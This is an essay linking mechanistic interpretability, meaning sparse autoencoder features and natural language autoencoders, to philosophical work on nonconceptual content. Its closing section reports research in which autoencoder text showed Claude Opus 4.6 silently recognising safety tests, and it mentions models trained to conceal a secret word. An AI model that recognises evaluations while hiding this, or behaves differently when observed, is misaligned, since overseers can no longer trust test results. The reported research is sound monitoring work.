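# Can interpretability validate model features that have no natural language description?

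## Features without descriptions and what it takes to validate one

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study how a neural network arrives at its output by examining the numbers it computes along the way. They look for features, which are recurring patterns in those numbers that each seem to stand for something, such as a language, a topic or a position in a line of text. They usually confirm what a feature stands for by writing a short description, called a label, and checking how well it predicts the feature's behaviour. This procedure has so far failed for some features. Whether researchers can still establish what such a feature represents is partly a philosophical question. Philosophers have long debated nonconceptual content, which is content that a state can have even though its bearer lacks the concepts needed to specify it.

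*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) examines a pair of features in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. The features, numbered 7541 and 2009, point in nearly opposite directions and fire on long unbroken stretches of text. In one document the pair seemed to separate facts about a casino from a search for a buyer, and in another, healthcare from a press conference. It is hard to think of a label that would cover both documents, but the features do affect what the model writes. The researchers pushed the model's internal state towards one feature or the other while it continued a text, then used a second language model to judge which feature's passages the continuation resembled. The second model rated about 4% of cases unclear when the comparison passages came from the same document, and 71% when they came from other documents. The researchers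 suspect that the pair works like a register that holds the current topic, though they could not rule out some general property too abstract for them to recognise.

### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the network computes a list of numbers called an activation. In Gemma 2 9B, a larger relative of the model above, each activation has 3,584 entries.

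Single neurons, the individual entries in such a list, are poor units of meaning because one neuron can respond to unrelated things. In a small model studied in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more things than it has neurons by using a direction, a fixed mixture of many neurons, for each thing and overlapping these directions. The overlap does limited harm because any one passage involves only a few of the things the model can represent.

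A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that tries to undo the overlap. It takes an activation x and computes a strength f for each feature in a large dictionary, with nearly all the strengths at zero. It then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + f₃(x)d₃ + …

Here d₁ is the direction of feature 1, f₁(x) is how strongly that feature fires on this activation, and b is a constant offset. The standard version is trained to reduce both the squared error of the reconstruction and the sum of the strengths. Penalizing the sum keeps most of the strengths at zero. One widely used SAE for Gemma 2 9B turns the 3,584 entries into 16,384 features. Nothing in the training refers to words or meanings, so the features come out as numbered directions, and somebody has to work out afterwards what, if anything, each one stands for.

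Interpretability papers tend to blur this last step because they use "feature" both for the pattern inside the network and for the thing in the world that the pattern tracks. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay that applies tools from the philosophy of cognitive science to AI, calls the first the vehicle and the second the content. On a map, the lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. In this sense, a feature is always the pattern, and its content is what the pattern represents. An SAE provides only patterns, so a researcher can know a feature's exact direction without knowing its content.

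### How researchers label a feature

In the standard procedure, other language models write and score the feature's description. A program first gathers excerpts on which the feature fires, ideally ranging from weak to strong activation. An "explainer" model then writes a description of them, typically ten to twenty tokens long according to *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). A scoring model receives the description and some text, but not the true activations, and predicts how strongly the feature will fire on each token. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values. Bricken and colleagues based each score on 540 predictions, from 60 excerpts of nine tokens. In some newer tests, the scorer only has to pick out the excerpts or tokens on which the feature fires.

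Scores have often been low. When OpenAI researchers tried the method on all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL in 2023, only about 1,000 scored 0.8 or higher on a scale from 0 to 1, as Feldhus and Kopf (2025) note in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*. SAE features do better than neurons, but many still lack a good label. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had three interpretability researchers sort the 16,384 features of a Gemma 2 9B dictionary. Each sorted about a hundred by hand, and a classifier extended their judgements to the rest. They rated 45 to 51% of the features as well explained and found no coherent pattern in roughly 7,100 to 7,600. The classifier was often wrong about individual features, so these totals are rough, but all three researchers found the same kind of failure to be the most common.

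Kim and colleagues attribute the incoherent group to the SAE and propose retraining it, but this may be premature for some of these features. The researchers had twenty excerpts per feature, and excerpts show what makes a feature fire, not what it does next. Features in late layers often directly affect the choice of the next token. For these, *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) treats the excerpts as often too diffuse to help and the tokens that the feature promotes as the better guide. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that such features may need their own category.

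### Four ways to lack a description

A feature may lack a description simply because nobody has found one yet. Bricken and colleagues found three features in one dictionary for base64, a code that writes arbitrary data as strings of letters and digits. One fired mainly on letters and another on digits, but the third, A/1/1544, followed no obvious rule. Its strong response to the token ICAgICAg, which decodes to six spaces in a row, was the clue that it was responding to base64 strings that encode ordinary text. Finding this description took extra work, and someone who had spent only a few minutes on twenty excerpts might reasonably have dismissed the feature as noise.

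Sometimes a description exists but is long or mathematical. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to break a line in text of fixed width. The model tracks the number of characters since the last line break. Its average activations for counts from 1 to 150 lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. Ten dictionary features cover the curve, each firing over its own range of counts, such as 35 to 55. When the researchers replaced the model's position on the curve with the average for a different count, its decision about the line break changed. The phrase "characters since the last line break" describes what the model tracks but omits the curve's shape, which only geometry can describe. The computation depends on that shape because the model estimates the room left on a line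 by rotating one such curve against another. Gurnee and colleagues could supply the geometry because they already knew which quantity to plot, and they expect the approach to be much harder for concepts that nobody knows how to parametrise.

Researchers can also have a good description of a feature that the model itself cannot describe. Suppose somebody asks Haiku how many characters the current line contains and it guesses badly, while a simple classifier reading its activations is typically off by about five. The model would then be unable to report the count, whatever the researchers knew about it. A network without language is the extreme case. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, by using Fourier transforms. Researchers understood the method only in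 retrospect, and the network could not report it because it outputs only answers to sums.

The remaining case is a feature that nobody could describe in any language available to researchers. Confirmed examples are hard to find, and failing to find a label does not confirm one, as the base64 feature shows. This example is therefore also hypothetical. Suppose a feature in a protein-folding model tracks some property of amino-acid sequences, and removing the feature ruins the model's predictions. The property matches no concept that biologists have or could learn, and no formula for it is shorter than the list of sequences that have it. Sharkey and colleagues give a reason to take this possibility seriously: people cannot predict a protein's structure from its sequence at all, so a network that can is presumably representing something in a way that people do not.

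### What "validate" can mean

Validating a feature can mean showing that it is a real pattern in the model rather than an artefact of the method that found it, that it represents one particular thing rather than another, or that the model uses it. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) make similar distinctions in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, and add practical usefulness as a separate criterion.

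With an easy feature, the evidence supports all the claims together. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fired. A second model, trained from a different random start, had a matching feature, with a correlation of 0.91. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text.

Other features pass one test and fail another, as when a label is accurate but the pattern it describes is an accident of the SAE. One of the researchers in Kim and colleagues' study noticed a feature that fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but skipped "state", which had its own feature. Each feature looks fine alone, but when the two are compared, the boundary between them looks like an artifact of the SAE. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) raise this worry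 more generally in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs with some parts held at or near random values. These SAEs scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of causal editing. In an artificial setting where the team had planted the true features, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9% of them while still reconstructing the data fairly well. Tests on untrained networks raise a related doubt.

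Conversely, a feature can respond to a consistent pattern but have the wrong label. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that an earlier method had labelled "third-person singular verbs". Text written to fit that label did not make the feature fire. It actually fired on the word "Hates" in film titles, so the earlier method had generalised wrongly from correct examples.

A feature can predict a model's behavior and still have little effect on it. In *The Culture Within* (2026), a study of how models handle cultural norms, features of the model Qwen predicted well whether it was about to depart from a norm stated to it. If the model relied on such a feature, switching it on should produce many more departures. Doing so raised the share of answers that departed from the norm only from 46.2% to 49.5%, and tripling the feature's strength left the share at 49.5%.

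Finally, a feature can be real and used by the model while its content stays obscure. One example is feature 14325 in Gemma 2 2B, from the same study as the casino pair. The text it fires on gives no clue to its content, and most of the tokens it promotes are odd ones that the model rarely saw in training. But when Sun and colleagues removed its direction from the activations, the model's predictions became markedly more concentrated on a few tokens, a far larger change than random features produced. The feature is also unlikely to be an artefact, because very few frequently firing features like it came back when the researchers deleted the space those features spanned and trained a new SAE on what was left. They think the model uses the direction to regulate its confidence. Whether that counts as a label is debatable, since "regulates confidence" describes what the feature does and not necessarily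 what it represents. Sun and colleagues have explained fewer than half of the features that fire this often.

Researchers can test whether an undescribed feature is real and whether the model uses it, because retraining an SAE and removing a direction don't require a description. Bricken and colleagues' test of what the Arabic feature represents did require one, since they had to know what to check for. They wrote a small program that estimated how likely each token was to be Arabic script, and compared its output with the feature's activation.

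What could confirm that a feature represents one thing and not another when there is no label to test? One answer is that this situation never arises, because enough words will capture any feature. Supporters of this view can point to natural language autoencoders, which *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes as pairs of models that turn an activation into text and rebuild the activation from the text. Others would look at the feature's responses, because they think a full enough record of what makes it fire shows what it represents. Others would change the feature and judge what it represents by the downstream effects. A view with roots in philosophy ties a feature's content to its functional role: what normally produces it, what the rest of the system does with it, and what it is for. Some deny that there is always an answer, because a feature may have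 no definite content.

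## What philosophers mean by content without concepts

The idea of nonconceptual content grew out of a debate about human perception, and it is easiest to understand by contrast with belief. Suppose Ana believes that her car is in the driveway. A physicist could describe the same situation as an arrangement of particles, but that would misdescribe her belief, because she isn't thinking about particles. Many philosophers conclude from cases like this that anyone who specifies what a person thinks or says should use only concepts that person has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* (2003, revised 2024) calls this rule the conceptual constraint.

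The rule is based on the requirement that a description of a mental state match how its bearer takes the world to be. If that depends entirely on the bearer's concepts, the description can't go beyond them. Defenders of nonconceptual content accept the requirement but deny that a person's concepts fully determine how the world seems to them. In their view, a faithful description of what a person sees may need words that the person wouldn't understand. An experience with nonconceptual content still represents the world as being a certain way, and it is wrong if the world isn't that way.

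Gareth Evans introduced the notion of content without concepts into analytic philosophy in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). One of his examples was hearing where a sound comes from. In *Nonconceptual Content and the Nature of Perceptual Experience*, Bermúdez and Macpherson explain that, for Evans, the state in the listener represents a direction because it varies with the direction of the sound and guides behaviour accordingly, so the listener needs no concept of direction. Evans added that such a state is a conscious experience only if it feeds into a system that thinks and applies concepts. He was thinking of blindsight, in which patients deny seeing anything in part of their visual field but guess well above chance about what is there. Bermúdez and Macpherson think he got the explanation backwards. The patients may be unable to think with the information because they don't experience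 it, in which case blindsight gives no reason to believe that experience requires concepts.

### Two shades of red

The best-known argument for nonconceptual content is that experience can be more fine-grained than the concepts of the person having it. Someone who looks at two colour chips side by side, in the nearly identical shades red27 and red29, can see that they differ. She has the concept red, and perhaps scarlet and crimson, but no concept that fits one chip and not the other. Her experience still represents the first chip as red27, since it would misrepresent that chip if the chip were really red29. An accurate description of her experience therefore has to use a concept, red27, that she lacks.

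John McDowell replied in *Mind and World* (1994) that Evans had considered only general concepts, the kind that colour names express. The woman can also look at a chip and think "that shade". This demonstrative concept gets its meaning partly from the thing it picks out, and it is exactly as specific as the colour she sees. People justify their beliefs by what they see, and McDowell held that only a state with conceptual content can justify a belief, so he concluded that experience must have conceptual content. Bill Brewer defended a similar position in *Perception and Reason* (1999).

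McDowell did not think every act of pointing expresses a concept. He cited Wittgenstein's example of a man who says "I know how tall I am" and puts his hand on top of his head to prove it. For "that shade" to express a concept, the woman must be able to keep thinking about the shade after the chip has gone, if only for a moment. Kelly (2001), in *Demonstrative Concepts and Experience*, used this requirement to argue against McDowell. In Kelly's version, the re-identification condition, someone has a demonstrative concept of a thing only if she can reliably recognise it again after an interval, which may be very short.

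Kelly supports the condition with a thought experiment. A man can tell a triangle from a square when he sees them together. An examiner then shows him the same triangle ten times, asking each time whether it is the shape that was on the left, and he answers yes five times and no five times. Kelly thinks nobody would say this man has the concept "that shape". But the same result would be unsurprising with two similar shades of green. Someone who compares two paint chips, prefers one and then drops both may be unable to say which is which. If so, her experience distinguished the shades, but by McDowell's own standard she had no demonstrative concept of either.

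Kelly thinks that failures like this are quite common, but his argument requires only that they are conceivable, because McDowell's view requires experience to be necessarily conceptual. Diana Raffman's 1995 observation that people can discriminate far more shades than they can remember also gives Kelly empirical support. In *Does Perception Have a Nonconceptual Content?* (2001), Peacocke adds that a better memory wouldn't save McDowell's view. Everyone sees a given shade for a first time, when there is nothing yet to recognise, and a person could lack the ability to remember shades but still see them in just as much detail.

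A conceptualist can avoid the memory argument by dropping the condition. Brewer later proposed revising it, and Philippe Chuard argued that no version of it is necessary. Kelly himself is unsure about McDowell's grounds for it, because a person looking at a colour can already think that it is darker than an apple and lighter than a Burgundy. He also admits that he has no complete answer to another objection, that the person comparing the chips has a single experience of "that difference" rather than an experience of each shade. The memory argument therefore defeats McDowell's version of the reply but leaves room for one with a less demanding idea of what a concept is.

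Heck (2000), in *Nonconceptual Content and the "Space of Reasons"*, defends Evans's idea against McDowell partly with a priority argument that does not depend on memory. The woman can think "that shade" because she sees the shade. If her experience explains how she comes to have the concept, the concept can't be what gives the experience its content. Brewer answered that Heck mistakes the kind of explanation involved. In his view, seeing the colour is entertaining a content that includes the concept "that shade", not a cause of her acquiring the concept, so neither comes before the other. This avoids the circularity, but it also means that anyone who sees a shade has a concept of it, which makes it hard to say what having the concept adds to seeing the shade.

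Peacocke makes a related argument about learning. When a child learns the concept pyramid from examples, her experience of an example must give her a good reason to apply the concept, or she could not learn from it. But the experience can't already involve the concept, because then she would not need the lesson. Peacocke concludes that the child can see something as pyramid-shaped without having the concept of a pyramid. A conceptualist might reply that she sees it as having "that shape". But this demonstrative contains the general concept shape, and Peacocke finds it implausible that a perceiver must have that concept before she can see things as having particular shapes.

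Even if McDowell were right that people can use demonstratives to form a concept for every detail they see, it wouldn't follow that they need those concepts to see the details, as Annalisa Coliva and José Luis Bermúdez have pointed out. His reply would remove one argument for nonconceptual content, but it wouldn't establish that experience is conceptual.

McDowell's worry about justification is independent of all this, and Peacocke responds to it by distinguishing a concept from what the concept refers to. Someone who says "I believe it's square because it looks that way" has given a reason in words. The phrase "that way" expresses a concept, but it refers to a way of looking that need not have concepts in it. People can therefore think about the nonconceptual content of their experience and ask whether it supports their beliefs. This seems right, and it shows that people can pick out and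 talk about a content of their own experience even when that content is nonconceptual.

### Nonconceptual states and nonconceptual contents

Heck also noticed that the argument from shades shows at most that a person can be in a state without having the concepts needed to specify what the state represents, which is less than the argument's supporters wanted. Heck calls this weaker claim the state view. The stronger content view holds that perceptions and beliefs have different kinds of content.

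Suppose a colour scientist believes that a chip is red27, and a passer-by who has never heard of red27 sees the chip. Both states could have the same content, for instance the set of all possible situations in which the chip is red27. Only the belief would require the concept of red27, and on the state view, that could be the whole difference between the two states. The view also makes it easy to explain how people come to believe exactly what they see.

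Bermúdez argued in 2007 that the state view depends on the content view. If a perception and a belief have the same kind of content, something must explain why only the belief requires concepts. The natural explanation is that their contents differ, which is the content view. A defender of the state view could reply that belief's functional role depends on a person's concepts and perception's does not, but Bermúdez thinks this only restates what needed explaining. Josefa Toribio reached a similar conclusion in 2008 from the demand for fidelity. If a specification of content must match how a creature takes the world to be, and how it takes the world to be depends on its abilities, then we can't properly attribute conceptual content to a creature that lacks concepts. If either Bermúdez or Toribio is right, every argument for nonconceptual states is also an argument for nonconceptual contents.

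Toribio's argument works only for those who accept the demand for fidelity, which not everyone does. Robert Stalnaker identifies the content of every belief with the set of possible worlds (complete ways things could be) in which the belief is true. Hardly anyone outside philosophy has a concept of possible worlds in this technical sense, so for Stalnaker all content is nonconceptual. A philosopher who agrees with him can still ask which states require concepts. On this approach, a state counts as nonconceptual because of a fact about its bearer, and somebody else may believe the same content and put it into words.

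### The Generality Constraint

Showing that perception has its own kind of content requires evidence about how that content is put together. Heck proposes in *Are There Different Kinds of Content?* that the early participants in the debate called a content conceptual if it had parts that a thinker could recombine. The test comes from Evans's Generality Constraint, under which a person who can think that *a* is *F* and that *b* is *G* must also be able to think that *a* is *G* and that *b* is *F*. For example, anyone who can think that Ana is tall and that Ben is tired can also think that Ana is tired.

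The weak form of the constraint is only that people's abilities follow this pattern. The strong form adds that they do so because thinking that Ana is tired draws on two separate abilities, one to think of Ana and one to think of something as tired. Heck requires the strong form, because a creature might follow the pattern by miraculous coincidence without its thoughts having parts.

Perception could fail the test in fairly ordinary ways. Heck imagines a visual system that represents which of two objects is closer only when they are near each other in the visual field. It might represent a lamp as closer than a chair, and the chair as closer than a door, but be unable to represent the lamp as closer than the door. The viewer could work this out, but it would not be part of what she saw. Heck leaves it to psychologists to determine whether human depth perception works like this.

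Beck (2011), in *The Generality Constraint and the Structure of Thought*, argues from evidence in cognitive science that some mental states violate the Generality Constraint and so have nonconceptual content. His main candidates are analog magnitudes, which are primitive representations of quantities such as number, distance and duration. These tend to be approximate, so a creature can tell two quantities apart only if their ratio is large enough. Suppose an animal can represent 10 things as fewer than 20, and 11 as fewer than 22 (the numbers are invented). The constraint requires that it can also represent 10 as fewer than 11, but it can't, because those two are too close together for it to distinguish.

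Critics can reply that the animal has vaguer concepts of amount, which do recombine. The dispute is partly about what it takes to have a concept. On the least demanding view, a creature has the concept of a circle if it can tell circles from other things, which would make much of what animals and infants perceive conceptual. The most demanding view requires the creature to be able to justify the judgement that something is a circle, so none of what animals and infants perceive would count as conceptual. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this question is unresolved, and the importance of nonconceptual content depends on the answer. Philosophers still rely on the notion. Ned Block's 2023 book on the border between seeing and thinking, as Beck summarises it, treats perception as inherently nonconceptual and picture-like in format.

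### Content in the machinery of the mind

The examples so far attribute content to whole people or animals, but cognitive scientists also attribute it to states of systems inside a person, which philosophers call subpersonal states. In David Marr's theory of vision, an early stage of processing finds edges by locating zero-crossings. Let *I*(*x*) be the brightness of a smoothed image at position *x* along a line. At an edge, brightness changes fast, so its slope *I*′(*x*) reaches a peak or a trough, and the second derivative *I*″(*x*) passes through zero. According to Marr's theory, everyone who can see has states that represent where these crossings are, although few of them know what a second derivative is.

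Grammar is a second example. Linguists in Noam Chomsky's tradition hold that speakers understand sentences by using tacit knowledge of syntactic rules. Linguists state these rules using technical concepts that most speakers never learn.

These states differ from unconscious beliefs, which still require concepts. At any given moment, most people are not consciously thinking that the Earth goes round the Sun, but their belief that it does requires the concepts Earth and Sun. The encyclopedia treats tacit rules differently because they are cut off from the rest of what a person believes. A speaker can combine her belief about the Earth with almost any other belief to reach a new conclusion, but she can't do this with a rule of syntax that her language system uses. Some philosophers resist the idea of content without concepts, including McDowell, who holds that subpersonal content is only "as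 if" content.

Athanassios Raftopoulos and Vincent Müller proposed in 2006 that being cut off in this way is what makes a content nonconceptual. An experiment published that year by Hansen and colleagues suggests otherwise. Participants who were asked to adjust the colour of a pictured banana until it looked grey made it slightly blue, because a grey banana still looked yellowish to them. Their knowledge of bananas had apparently changed the colour they saw. But a person who knew nothing about bananas, and had no concept of that shade of yellow, could still experience the same colour. Fiona Macpherson concludes that concepts can help cause an experience that does not require them.

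Philosophers also use nonconceptual content to explain tacit knowledge, which people have but can't put into words. Bermúdez and Cahen (2022), in *Implicit cognition in relation to the conceptual/nonconceptual distinction*, consider a speaker's grasp of her language and practical skills such as riding a bicycle. In both cases there is good reason to say that the person knows something, because the knowledge explains what she does, but she can't state it. Bermúdez and Cahen explain both facts by supposing that she has representations with nonconceptual content. She counts as knowing something because she has these representations, and she can't articulate it because she lacks the concepts needed to state it. Their view falls between two others. One treats know-how as conceptual knowledge, and so struggles to explain why it is hard to put into words, and the other treats it as a bare ability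 with no representations behind it.

A lack of concepts probably does not fully explain why some knowledge can't be reported. A linguist has all the concepts needed for a theory of her own grammar, but she can't discover its rules by introspection. She has to study sentences, as she would for any other language. She can't report her tacit knowledge of the rules at least partly because it is cut off from the processes that produce her reports, and teaching her more vocabulary would not change that.

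### How to specify a content that its bearer cannot

A theorist who isn't limited to the bearer's concepts needs another way to specify exactly what a state represents. *A Study of Concepts* (Peacocke, 1992) gives the most developed one. It starts with a point in the perceiver's body and a set of axes through it, such as up, forward and left. For each point the perceiver can just distinguish in her visual field, the theorist specifies whether there is a surface there and, if so, its orientation, solidity, hue, brightness and saturation. Many complete ways of filling the space around the perceiver will match this specification. The set of all of them is the content of her experience, which Peacocke calls scenario content, and the experience is correct if the actual scene is in the set.

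Scenario content is as fine-grained as experience, since surfaces of the shades red27 and red29 give different sets of matching scenes. It also specifies distances without units. A person who sees a cup at a definite distance does not usually see it as being a certain number of inches or centimetres away, and the set of matching scenes does not depend on either unit.

However, scenario content can't distinguish between two ways of seeing the same shape. For example, a square turned through 45 degrees might have corners at (0, 1), (1, 0), (0, −1) and (−1, 0). A viewer can see it as a tilted square or as an upright diamond. The surfaces are in the same places either way, so the scenario content is the same, but the two experiences are different. Peacocke therefore adds a second layer of content, made up of objects, properties and relations. The figure is symmetrical about four lines. Two, *x*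 = 0 and *y* = 0, run through opposite corners and bisect the angles. The other two, *y* = *x* and *y* = −*x*, bisect the sides. Someone who sees a diamond perceives the symmetry about the lines through the corners, and someone who sees a square perceives the symmetry about the lines through the sides. Neither needs the concept of symmetry, angle or bisector.

The symmetry a viewer perceives affects what they may reasonably conclude. In Peacocke's account, perceiving symmetry about the bisectors of the angles supports the judgement "that's a regular diamond", while perceiving it about the bisectors of the sides supports "that's a square". He counts square and regular diamond as distinct concepts, even though they apply to the same shape, because a rational person could accept one judgement without accepting the other.

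Other theories of content handle the case differently. On one theory, the content of an experience is the set of possible worlds in which the experience is correct. The two experiences then seem to have the same content, because a figure in that position is a square in exactly the worlds in which it is a regular diamond. Michael Tye adopts a Russellian account, named after Bertrand Russell, on which content consists of the objects and properties that a state represents. When someone sees a blue carpet, the content of the experience is the carpet and the property of being blue. Tye can't appeal to two ways of perceiving squareness, because his theory doesn't include ways of perceiving properties in content. He says instead that the experiences differ in which other properties they represent. The viewer who sees a square also sees it as tilted, while the viewer who sees a diamond sees it as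 upright.

None of these accounts obviously suits every kind of state. Scenario content was designed for perception and doesn't apply to tacit grammar, which isn't about surfaces in space. Some philosophers specify subpersonal contents by what a mechanism evolved to detect, and others specify the contents of animal perception by what the animal can do in its surroundings.

### The step from nonconceptual to indescribable

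In each of these cases, a theorist stated the content using concepts that the bearer lacked. Peacocke makes this point explicitly about music. If a pianist plays middle C and the F sharp above it together, a listener may hear the interval as an augmented fourth or as a diminished fifth, and these sound different. The listener can hear either one without knowing the music theory that the theorist uses to describe the difference. The standard definition of nonconceptual content concerns only the bearer's concepts, so a bearer can be unable to report a nonconceptual content that a theorist can describe fully and exactly.

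Content would be indescribable if nobody who might study it could specify it in ordinary words, mathematics or examples. To conclude that nonconceptual content is indescribable, a philosopher would also have to show that the theorist, like the perceiver, lacks the necessary concepts and can't acquire them. The arguments in this debate don't support that further premise. Philosophers make these arguments by telling the reader what the perceiver represents and then pointing out that the perceiver couldn't have said it, so somebody has described the content in every successful example.

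One way to argue that some content is indescribable is to set a stricter standard for describing it faithfully. For the purposes of his argument, Kelly assumes with McDowell that only the subject's own resources can properly characterise an experience. If so, it seems that nobody can properly put the content into words when the subject lacks the concepts. But the experience of red27 would then be indescribable, even though a colour scientist can say exactly which shade it represents. The scientist's description is good enough for anyone who wants to know what a state tracks. Kelly himself notes that one could defend characterising experience from the third person.

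Heck's discussion of maps suggests a better argument, based on format. People find their way around partly by using mental maps. If we wrote down the content of a map of Boston as one enormous sentence, many other sentences with the same clauses in different orders would be equally good. Nothing in the map would favour one of them, because a map isn't divided into clauses. Every sentence also has a negation, but no map represents simply that things are *not* arranged as another map shows them. No sentence therefore shares the map's structure, but the map's content may still be describable, since each of those sentences could be accurate and complete. Heck thinks a theorist could capture the content more naturally in geometrical terms. The curve that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to track line length is similar, in that we can name the quantity in a phrase and describe the rest geometrically.

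The remaining possibility is that some states represent properties for which people could never form a concept, as in the hypothetical protein-folding model. If so, some features would have no natural language description. But this is a claim about the limits of human learning, not about perception or nonconceptual content, and the arguments about shades, maps and magnitudes neither support it nor rule it out.

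Pointing doesn't solve the problem either. A perceiver who lacks a word for a shade can still think "that shade", because she sees it. Researchers have no such experience of what a model's feature represents. They can refer to feature 7541 in Gemma 2 2B by its number and re-identify it without error whenever it fires, but this picks out the pattern, not its content. The phrase "whatever feature 7541 represents" does refer to the content, if there is one, but an example from McDowell shows how little this achieves. A person who wants her walls painted the shade of a rose she saw on a certain day, but no longer remembers the shade, can pick out exactly one colour by description without knowing which colour it is.

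## The view that any feature can be put into words

The most optimistic view is that every unlabeled feature has a good description that somebody will find with enough work, as happened with the third base64 feature. There are good reasons to believe this. Labels are usually short because researchers ask for short ones, so we can't infer much from their length about what language can express. A description can run to several paragraphs, include a formula or point to examples, and people can coin new words. The cases from philosophy also fit this view, since a theorist could always state the content that the perceiver couldn't.

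Even a small change of format, such as giving a neuron several descriptions instead of one, can help. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) sorted the passages that most strongly activate a neuron into five groups and had a language model describe each group separately. They scored each description by how well the neuron's activity separated text written to fit the description from random text, with 0.5 as chance and 1 as perfect. For neurons in GPT-2 XL, the best of the five descriptions scored 0.85 on average, against 0.64 for the single description from an older method. Much of this gain comes from picking the best of five, since the average across all five was 0.65. The method brought no gain for SAE features.

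An activation is a finite list of numbers, so anyone can put it into words by reading the numbers aloud, but this doesn't explain what the activation represents. The more interesting claim is that words can always explain this in terms a reader can understand. Natural language autoencoders provide the best evidence for that claim. Their main difficulty is that they are trained on how well a second network can recover the numbers, not on whether the description tells a reader what the activation represents.

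### How a natural language autoencoder works

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built natural language autoencoders (NLAs) for three of Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), describes the method as turning Claude's thoughts into text. Unlike a sparse autoencoder (SAE), an NLA converts an activation directly into English.

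An NLA has two parts, both adapted from the model under study. The verbaliser is a full copy of that model. Its prompt asks for a description of an activation, and the activation itself replaces one of the prompt's tokens. The verbaliser writes a few short paragraphs in response. The reconstructor is a copy of the model's layers up to the one the activation came from. It receives only the verbaliser's text and outputs a list of numbers as long as the activation.

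Let h be the activation and ĥ the reconstructor's output. The loss is the squared distance between them, averaged over many activations:

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The researchers compare this with the error of a system that ignores its input and always outputs the average activation, h̄. The result is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

With an FVE of 0.7, the remaining error is 30% of what always guessing the average would give.

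The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, in which each training step moves its output a little closer to h. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning instead, because its output is a choice of words and the error doesn't vary smoothly from one word to the next. It writes descriptions of an activation, and training makes the ones that led to a smaller error more likely.

The loss does not require the text to be true, or even readable. In early experiments that started from plain copies of the model, some runs ended in garbled text even though FVE kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave both parts a warm start. They cut passages off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model would be thinking about at each one. They then trained the verbaliser to produce these answers from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations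 from the answers. The warm start alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. During reinforcement learning, a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, kept the verbaliser's word choices close to those it had learned in the warm start. The finished NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

### Evidence that the text describes the model

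If an NLA's text describes what an activation represents, editing the text should have predictable effects on the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on Claude Opus 4.6 as it completed a couplet about someone who saw a carrot and had to grab it. At the end of the first line, before the model had written the second, the NLA's text repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "carrots" to "cheese" and "habit" to "house". They ran the original and edited text through the reconstructor, took the difference between the two outputs, and added it to the model's activation at the line break. About half the time, the model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit". Some of the other completions were odd, such as a line about a mouse in the house of a cat.

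A second experiment suggests that an edit can do more than make the words in it more likely, which might be all that an edit full of mice does. The model had a system prompt saying that even numbers earned a reward, and when a user asked it for an odd number, it nearly always gave an even one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's text and applied the difference as before, the model gave odd numbers much more often. A random change of the same kind had less effect. The edit contained no numbers for the model to copy, so it probably changed something about how the model represented its situation.

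NLA text has also led researchers to a fact they could check independently. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA's text mentioned the language well before the model used it, and in the Russian case before the prompt contained any obvious clue. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

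All this concerns whole activations, in which many features may be active at once, and an NLA doesn't show which part of the activation a phrase comes from. The difference between two activations is closer to a single feature. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) compared models that conceal a secret word with the original models, which lack the secret. Applying an NLA to the difference in activations revealed the word for most of the models. But a secret word is easy to put into words, so this result is weak evidence about features that have resisted labelling.

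Claims about what a model believes are harder to check because nobody can observe the belief directly. During safety tests, the NLA's text sometimes stated that Opus 4.6 was being tested when the model's own output did not mention a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore changed conditions that should affect the belief. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response as showing awareness if the NLA's text for any of those tokens mentioned a test.

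They first compared tests with ordinary use. The rate of awareness exceeded 5% on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model's outputs never expressed suspicion. In ordinary coding sessions the rate was two in 50, and both sessions were about designing evaluations. They then pushed the model's activations towards or away from a direction associated with being tested, and the rate rose or fell accordingly on all six evaluations they tried. Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more like real requests, and the rate fell or stayed level on every one.

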